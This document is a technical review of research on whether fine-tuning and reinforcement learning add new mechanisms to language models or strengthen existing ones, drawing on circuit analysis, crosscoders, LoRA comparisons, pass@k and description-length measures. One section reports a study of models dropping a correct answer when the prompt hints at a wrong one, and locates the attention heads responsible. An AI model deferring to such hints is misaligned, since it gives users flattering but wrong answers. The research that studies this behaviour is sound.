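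"Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks" (Jain et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of it. Removing a few weights or neurons could make the model do the old task again, and a few steps of training on the old data also revived the ability. A linear classifier could still read the old answers from the model's activations. The results were similar in language models trained on simple children's stories.

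These experiments show how a network can seem to lose an ability it still has. They are less informative about tasks for which the model has no useful ability for fine-tuning to wrap. Jain and colleagues assume that a large pretrained model will nearly always have some relevant ability, and they study fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining.

### Strengthening existing tendencies

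Two studies from 2026 apply similar tests to the training that turns language models into assistants. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, examined what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. They trained the same Qwen2.5-1.5B assistant in nine ways. On one test, DPO raised how often it followed the prompt from 59% to 96%. SFT on examples of such conflicts produced a moderate gain, and RL produced little or none, though most of its rewards did not target this behaviour.

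Separate searches on most of the trained models identified the eight heads, out of 336, that mattered most in each. Every search found seven or eight of the starting model's top eight. The same search on a fact-recall task found none of them, so these heads are not important for every task.

Gupta and Gupta also estimated, before any further training, a direction in the model's activations that separates following the prompt from following memory. Adding this direction to the starting model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. After they trained the model on conflicting examples, subtracting the direction left it following the prompt in 27% of cases, compared with 67% when they subtracted a random direction. The behaviour as a whole therefore depends on the direction, but training had added only about six points on a slightly different measure, so the much larger drop can't isolate what training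 changed. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so some of the mechanism may come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined the pretrained models in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which studies why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." In three of five models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

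Copying the base model's query and output weights for the main attention heads into the assistant barely changed how often it followed hints. Most base models also followed hints in plain text, but rarely answered correctly in chat format at all. LoRA training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made the base version of Llama-3.1-8B follow hints in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

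A final stage of RL then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two pairs of models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the pre-RL and post-RL versions. For hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In one pair, swapping some random sets of layers had as large an effect, but those sets included a layer with an important head of the circuit. When they tried 20 new random sets for each pair that excluded such layers, every set moved the behaviour less than 30% of the way.

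RL seems here to have changed the information that reaches the heads more than the heads themselves. This would be reuse by a count of heads, but it might be rewiring by a count of connections.

### Arithmetic that the base model mostly got wrong

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found reuse because their models could already do the tasks. They chose five kinds of math problem on which the 1.4-billion-weight model Pythia did badly, then trained it with LoRA. At each of a series of checkpoints, they kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They measured change as

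change rate = average over steps of (items added or removed) / (items in the first circuit)

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the circuit's nodes and edges changed from one checkpoint to the next. Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by reconnecting existing components.

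Part of the difference between nodes and edges comes from how they are counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one edge. If a head has ten edges and swaps nine of them for others, that counts as 18 edge changes (nine removed and nine added) but no node change. An edge near the 5% cutoff can also enter or leave the circuit after a tiny change in its score. Wang and colleagues found that the circuits stayed fairly stable when they altered the prompts, much more so than in an untrained network. Some turnover remained, though, and the change rate doesn't subtract it.

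The base model's circuit is also hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the model solved only 18% of sums with numbers up to 300, so a faithful circuit mostly reproduces how the model gets them wrong. We expect a circuit that produces wrong answers to differ from one that produces right answers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the edge changes matter by giving a higher LoRA rank to the five layers with the most changes. The table compares this with giving the same ranks to five random layers. Scores are percentages, averaged over five runs for the LoRA methods.

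| Task | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Most-changed layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, up to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 81.7 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.7 |

The most-changed layers did better than the random layers on all five tasks, by more than ten points on sequences, which suggests that the changes are more than noise. However, the learning rate for the most-changed layers on sequences was 0.0006, twice that of the others, and the paper doesn't list the rates for the random layers. The result would also fit if fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms in the most-changed layers.

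Wang and colleagues also trained the model on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the base model solved 0.9%. The resulting circuit shared 69 of its 100 strongest edges with the combined circuits for addition and multiplication, so the model may have built the new skill partly from existing ones. However, the addition and multiplication circuits already share 51 of their 100 strongest edges, which makes the overlap less striking.

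Fine-tuning doesn't always reconfigure a model for an unfamiliar task. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, trained GPT-2 on written versions of a neuroscience experiment. Each prompt gives numerical evidence about motion and colour, with a cue for which to use. A copy of GPT-2 trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples to do as well. Removing heads from its first layer hurt its performance most, and these heads attended to the numbers. The fine-tuned model depended on later heads with general attention patterns, which Lin thinks it learned in pretraining. But this is a single task, and Lin relied largely on inspecting the attention patterns. The comparison also shows only that pretraining leads to a different solution, not that the later heads had the same function before fine-tuning.

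### New heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits before and after models learned to write out long chains of reasoning. In distilled models, about two-thirds of the attention heads in the base circuit remained active, and many new ones became active. SFT also added heads steadily. GRPO added fewer heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly adjusts existing pathways, while SFT and distillation add new ones.

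They then switched off five to ten heads in two distilled models. The table gives percentage scores.

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| | new | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| | found only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 |
| 7 billion weights | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| | new | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
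| | found only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered every score, but on AIME 2024 the drop was a single problem out of 30. In the larger model, removing them raised both AIME scores. A head that is active after training therefore doesn't necessarily contribute to the new skill. The search for each model's circuit also used answers in that model's own style, so some heads may look new because the trained model writes differently.

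*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. After SFT, the model's circuit kept about 52% of the heads in the base model's circuit. Training that model further with RL raised the share to about 68%. The paper connects this to RL's tendency to forget less. However, the RL model's outputs were further from the base model's than the SFT model's were, which is an exception to the link between KL divergence and forgetting proposed in *RL's Razor*.

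These circuits are so large that much of the overlap could be chance. The SFT circuit contains 265 of the model's 576 heads, so a random set of that size would include 46% of the base circuit. A random set the size of the RL circuit would include 51%. The RL circuit includes 68% of the base circuit, which is clearly above chance, but the SFT circuit includes 52%, which is only slightly above it. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search selects many heads unreliably. Running the search twice on the same model would help to tell which.

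*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) suggests that the form of the training data matters too. The paper compared which parts of different models influence whether they refuse a harmful request. After SFT on written-out reasoning, Gemma-2-9B relied mainly on MLP blocks. In this respect, it was more like Llama-3.1-8B after the same kind of training than like Gemma after ordinary SFT. Qwen3-8B relied mainly on MLP blocks after every kind of training, so the effect does not appear in every model.

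### Comparing features instead of heads

A single head can do several jobs, so some researchers compare features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for particular concepts. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary of features for two models. For an input x, it approximates their activations as

h_base(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_base and h_chat(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_chat

Here fⱼ(x) is the activation of feature j, which is the same for both models, and the vectors d show how each model represents the feature. The formula omits a constant term. If dⱼ_base is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

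Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such features are artifacts of the method. The original crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of both vectors, which can push dⱼ_base to zero even when the base model has a weak form of the feature. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with different features in the two models. For Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model failed a test for these problems.

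A version without the penalty, which keeps only the most active features in each batch, found more features that passed. These responded to harmful requests, questions about the model itself and false statements by the user. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and added the top half to the base model's activations. This closed 50% of the KL gap to the chat model early in a reply, and adding the bottom half closed 6%, so the features account for a real part of the change in behaviour.

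*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) improves the method for narrow fine-tuning by reserving part of the dictionary for differences between the models. It found relevant features in all ten of its test models, while earlier versions found them in four to six.

Even a genuine chat feature may not be new, though. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Gupta and colleagues' results on hints are an example of an existing mechanism becoming active in a new format.

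### Circuits after LoRA and full fine-tuning

The few direct comparisons find similar circuits after LoRA and full fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues tested two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with each method. Both tracked objects with the same accuracy, and the original 72 heads preserved almost the same share of that accuracy in each. However, the heads that handle position did better after full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that edges changed more than nodes with both methods, but they compared only the rates of change and did not report how many edges the two final circuits shared.

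So the weight differences that Shuttleworth and colleagues found, such as intruder dimensions, don't necessarily produce different circuits for a task. They may matter more for other abilities, which a circuit for one task doesn't cover.

LoRA also makes it harder to separate new parts from old ones. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) treats individual directions within the adapters as the nodes of a circuit. Many of these newly trained directions affect the token's vector only through their block's frozen attention or MLP computation, so they work by controlling existing mechanisms.

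### Why the studies disagree

The starting model's ability explains some of the disagreement. Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well and GPT-2 could nearly always pick the right name, while Pythia failed most of the math problems. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes whether the base model started at 47%, as on sums up to 100, or at 16%, as on sequences. Low starting scores can also have different causes. DPO raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B followed the prompt from 36% to 96%, and the model's top eight heads stayed the same. The model could presumably already find the answer in the prompt and only had to learn to choose it, whereas Pythia had to compute its answers and usually got them wrong before fine-tuning.

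The answer depends at least as much on what researchers count. Wang and colleagues agree that circuits keep most of their nodes. Prakash and colleagues did not restrict the edges between the heads they kept, so their test could have missed some rewiring, although they confirmed that the heads kept their roles. Their results can also be read as evidence that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms, because the circuit grew from 72 heads to 175, but the original heads alone preserved nearly 90% of the final accuracy.

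The comparison is less certain because the circuits differ in faithfulness. Chhabra and colleagues' circuits reproduced more than 98% of the model's performance. Most of Wang and colleagues' circuits exceeded 80%, but the addition circuit found before fine-tuning reached only 78%, so it may omit important parts. The studies also measure performance differently, using accuracy, the gap between two scores or KL divergence. And a model with backup heads may have several faithful circuits, so finding different circuits before and after fine-tuning doesn't prove that training changed anything.

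Model size explains little. The largest of the three models Wang and colleagues compared, with 6.7 billion weights, changed the most. But the three models come from different families, and other studies found strong reuse in Llama and Qwen models of about that size. A better test would apply both ways of counting to one model, on tasks ranging from those it can do to those it can't.

### What would count as a new mechanism?

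Suppose a base model adds the digits of two numbers correctly but never carries. After fine-tuning, one head moves the carried 1 to the next column. To show that this is a new mechanism, researchers would need to establish several things:

- Removing the head makes the model fail at sums with a carry but not at sums without one.
- No part of the base model does the same job, even with other prompts or with its activations shifted.
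- The function appears again when training is repeated, though perhaps in another head.
- The two models' circuits differ more than two circuits found separately in the same model.

None of these studies provides all of this evidence. Wang and colleagues found new edges but did not identify what they compute. Park and colleagues found new heads, but removing them sometimes improved the model.

The answer also depends on whether a new arrangement of existing components counts as a new mechanism. Suppose the base model can already add and multiply, and fine-tuning only connects the two abilities so that the model can solve two-step problems. Everything except the connection then comes from pretraining. Prakash and colleagues would probably call this an enhancement, while Wang and colleagues would probably call it a new circuit.

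## Does a small sufficient update show that the ability was already there?

Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school math from 76% to 91%. Thirteen parameters can't hold everything a model needs to solve such problems, so the model must already have had some of it. But this doesn't show that the model could already solve the additional problems before training. The update may have added something small that the model lacked, or let it use an ability that was in its weights but that it couldn't use before.

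### The argument from 208 bits

The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take 16 bits each, or 208 in all. Those bits can pick out one of at most 2^208 models. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Given the starting model, 208 bits are enough to specify a model that solves 91% of the problems.
2. Without the starting model, specifying one would take far more than 208 bits.
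3. So most of the necessary information was already in the starting model.

In plain text, 208 bits is 26 characters, about the length of "Let's think step by step." The same 208 bits could store about 20 three-digit answers. The 15-point gain amounts to about 200 test problems, so the update can't be a list of answers and must change something general about how the model works.

The first premise is only meaningful if the method fixes the directions of change before training on the task. Otherwise we could fully fine-tune a model from W to W + ΔW, then go back to W and train a single number t in W + tΔW. That one number would be enough to turn the old model into the new one, but ΔW would hold all the information about the task. TinyLoRA avoids this problem because its directions come from the pretrained weights and a random number generator.

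Small updates also work without those directions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

### What would the ability cost without the starting model?

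The second premise is harder to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If C(T) is that length for a program that starts from nothing, and C(T | θ) is the length for a program that can use a model's weights θ, then

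information about the task in the model = C(T) − C(T | θ)

Any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit on either length. But no general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure C(T) or the difference.

Some tasks that look hard have a low C(T). In the 2018 experiments on intrinsic dimension, training about 750 numbers was enough for a randomly initialised network to classify handwritten digits at 90% of normal performance. At 32 bits each, that is 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, plus some short code. The network had no earlier training, so the small size of the update reflects how simple the task is.

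C(T) also doesn't account for running time. A program that contains only the rules of Go and a training procedure has a short description, yet with enough computation it can start from random weights and reach superhuman play by playing against itself. Turning TinyLoRA's 208 bits into a finished model takes only an SVD and some matrix multiplication. A fair version of the second premise should put the same limit on computation.

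For tasks that depend on arbitrary facts, we can estimate the minimum number of bits needed to specify those facts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the English-to-French translation score of Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU with a 3,992-bit program. Matching 5,000 French words to a shuffled list of their English meanings would take about 54,000 bits if every pairing were equally likely. The true figure is lower because many French words resemble English ones, but the program clearly relied on French that the model had already learned.

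Grade-school math problems are also written in ordinary language, and understanding them requires knowing thousands of arbitrary word meanings, so the second premise holds for the task as a whole. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B and never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model.

The argument is much weaker for the 15 points that training added. The model that adds digits but never carries is again a useful example. The rule for carrying fits in a sentence, so a tiny update might be able to encode it. Most of the information needed for addition would then have been in the model before the update, but carrying would still be new.

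### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The 2023 paper *LIMA*, by Zhou and colleagues, made a similar idea well known. They turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which style and format to use.

Critics pointed out that performance often keeps rising well beyond a few thousand examples, which it shouldn't do if the ability was already there. Others trained only a model's output layer and found this was not enough for reasoning tasks.

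Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a curve that shows the best score they could reach at each program length. A program could contain a prompt, a set of compressed training examples or an adapter. On GSM8K, their pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs scored hardly any better.

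The curve addresses the first group's criticism by showing that a short program can give most of the performance, while the last few points require a much longer one. Training only the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't accept its failure as evidence against the hypothesis. However, they don't specify how long a "superficial" program may be or how well it must perform, which makes their version of the hypothesis very hard to refute.

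Their results also show that the program length needed for a good score depends on when in training we measure it. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model. After its makers trained it as an assistant, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought little further gain. That training included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

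This matters for the 13-number result because Morris and colleagues also started from an assistant. The small update suggests that most of the ability was there before their RL began, but that ability may have come from the earlier fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

### In the weights but out of reach

Even if the information was in the starting model, the model may have been unable to use it. Files of encrypted books contain all the text, but nobody can read it without the key, which may be only 128 bits long. Similarly, a network could contain useful components that no ordinary prompt activates together.

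Morris and colleagues suggest a less extreme possibility, that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change. Learning to write longer solutions may take very few parameters, and in their runs larger updates tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards.

A simple change in a model's behavior can greatly improve its success rate on long problems. Suppose a solution needs 200 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. It will solve the problem about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If an update teaches the model to check its work, and this raises the probability to 0.99 per step, it will succeed in about 13% of attempts. The model can then solve problems that it would never have solved in practice, even though the update only taught it to check.

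*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* provides evidence that the starting model matters. Fine-tuning on 29 written-out solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Instruct substantial reasoning ability. The same examples improved the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight versions only slightly or made them worse. The ability evidently didn't come from the examples alone, and the larger model supplied something the smaller ones lacked.

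### Giving the base model many attempts

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the starting model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

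1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the RL-trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of success is 5% for the base model and 45% for the RL-trained model. With 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success is 99.9% for the base model and 50% for the RL-trained model.

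Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models were better at small k, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at k = 128. During one of their own RL runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

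Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, especially when answers are short numbers. To check for this, the researchers read each model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had found a correct answer to 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. The RL-trained model also had 25 such problems, and 23 of them had at least one valid solution. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

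Yue and colleagues then measured how probable the RL-trained model's solutions were under the base model. The solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write, though this test covered only two competition problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's answers beat its own base model at every k. They conclude that current RL methods don't go beyond the base model's reasoning, while learning from a stronger model can.

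Rajani and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in their 2025 paper "Scalpel vs. Hammer". According to its title, RL with GRPO amplifies existing capabilities, while SFT replaces them.

A model that solves a problem only once in many attempts has the ability in a weak sense, though. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, and choosing one of 256 attempts takes 8 bits per problem. That is more than 10,000 bits of outside help over the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The 208-bit update improves the model's answers without anyone selecting the right ones.

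### Later results on both sides

Several later experiments found problems that only the RL-trained model solved. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights to write formal specifications for programs, first with SFT and then with RL. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 85.7% of the problems and the RL model solved 96.3%. The RL model needed only eight attempts per problem to solve more than the SFT model did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model never solved, and failed on one that the SFT model did solve.

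*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with five levels of difficulty. At the hardest levels, the pretrained model produced almost no complete solutions even with 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

The evidence from *KARL* (2026) is weaker. After RL, a search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. But RL-trained models usually do better than their base models when attempts are few, and 16 may be too few for the base model to catch up.

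Some of the evidence that the ability was already there is also weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL sharpens a model without expanding what it can do, because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so this was a drop from 20 solved problems to 19.

An average can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but a larger number of previously solved problems were no longer solved, so overall pass@256 did not show the gain. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Even without training, a problem that the model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in one batch of 256 and a 40% chance of being solved in the next.

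In another experiment from that study, the researchers trained only on groups of attempts with a particular success rate. Training on groups with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on groups with more successes could lower it. RL may therefore narrow a model's range partly because it keeps training on problems the model can already solve.

The two sides also need to agree on what counts as going beyond the base model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) requires a problem that the RL-trained model can solve and the base model can't, however many attempts it gets. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce any answer. That paper therefore allowed 4,096 attempts per problem on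 AIME 2025. A model trained with the paper's RL method solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved.

The sampling method can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Both Yue and colleagues and *AuXSpec* sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a solution needs a token that has a probability of 1% and falls outside this group, the model will never produce it, however many attempts it gets. RL could raise the token's probability to 10%, which would bring it into the group and make the ability look new.

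RL sometimes expands and sometimes narrows the set of problems a model can solve in a few hundred attempts. A small update can produce either result, and neither shows whether the model gained a new mechanism. Studies of circuits address that question more directly.

### New facts have to be stored

Arbitrary facts are different, because a model can't work them out from general ability. A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits, so 208 bits can store six. An adapter that teaches a model a thousand such numbers has to hold about 33,000 bits.

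*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* tested this with a phone book of fictional people and with false statements such as "Paris is in Italy." The researchers trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of this material. At a fixed rank, recall fell as they added entries, and it fell sooner at lower ranks.

The base model mattered less here than it usually does for reasoning. In a test with questions about recent research papers, results improved little as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion weights, although they improved clearly with size below and above that range. The form of the training data made a large difference. An adapter on Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.2 on the researchers' scale when trained on the original text alone, and 6.8 when they added summaries, rewrites, and questions with answers.

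An adapter can store arbitrary data even when the network it is attached to is untrained. Tan and colleagues attached rank-16 adapters to a randomly initialised network and to a pretrained one of the same design. The random network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because it could not make any token very likely. After they added one trainable number to scale its outputs, it stored 3.23, compared with 2.96 for the pretrained network with the same addition, so pretraining gave no advantage for storing data without any pattern.

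When *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) applied LoRA to real language-understanding tasks, however, a pretrained RoBERTa did better than a randomly initialized one at the same rank.

Tan and colleagues also compared how much information SFT and RL store. They trained rank-4 adapters for a small Qwen model on questions about made-up personnel records. Most answers were in the prompt, but a few were secrets that the model could learn only from training, such as a two-digit code for a particular user. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones, while RL stored none.

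RL failed because the model has to write a correct answer before it can be rewarded for one. It never guessed an eight-digit secret correctly. For a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most ten of its 1,536 guesses were right. RL still reached 100% accuracy on questions whose answers were in the prompt. When an RL update with a right-or-wrong reward works, that alone suggests the model could already produce some correct answers, whatever the size of the update.

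Learning a new language would involve both arbitrary facts and general rules. Hu and colleagues guessed that a small rank would not be enough for this, but they did not test it. The French result does not test it either, because the model already knew French.

### Measuring how much a model learns

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate eliciting an ability from teaching one by counting the bits a model absorbs. They record the loss on each example before the model trains on it, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

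EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (final loss on a new example)

Here n is the number of examples. If four answers take 8, 4, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and a new answer takes 1 bit with the finished model, the excess description length (EDL) is 14 − 4 = 10 bits. If the labels are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new examples, and the EDL is about zero.

One example can be enough when the model only has to choose among things it can already do. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single training answer shows which kind of reply the user wants. If the three kinds are equally likely, identifying the right one takes only about 1.6 bits of information.

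Donoway and colleagues go further and say that a label can provide much more information about the right rule than the label itself contains. This can't be true on average. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", seeing "yes" provides 10 bits about which rule is right, but that happens only once in 1,024 cases, so the average is about 0.01 bits per label.

The experiments in *Bits That Count* suggest two signs that training is teaching something new. First, the EDL per example initially rises as the dataset grows, whereas in elicitation it falls from the start. Second, LoRA begins to trail full fine-tuning only above about 1 bit per trained parameter, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation. The paper also reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

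In the most convincing test, first teaching the model a skill such as multiplication in another form reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. Prior ability can therefore make the necessary update much smaller. But a small update doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because a simple enough new rule would also take few bits. EDL also depends on the training method, doesn't show how the model improved, and so far covers only supervised training.

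### A large update can contain little that is new

A large update doesn't show that the model learned something new, either. If we reorder the neurons in an MLP block and adjust the matrices to match, nearly every weight changes but the network computes exactly the same function.

Ordinary fine-tuning updates also contain less information than their size suggests. Anyone with the starting model, the training data, the code and the random seed could recreate the update exactly. For SmolLM3, Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the largest dataset at about 30 million bits. Some compression methods store an update with 1 bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for this model, which is a hundred times as much.

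Much of an update may also contribute little to performance on the task. In the RL updates that Ye and colleagues studied, most of the squared size lay outside the strongest direction. Yet keeping only that direction and enlarging it can preserve nearly all of a model's accuracy on math.
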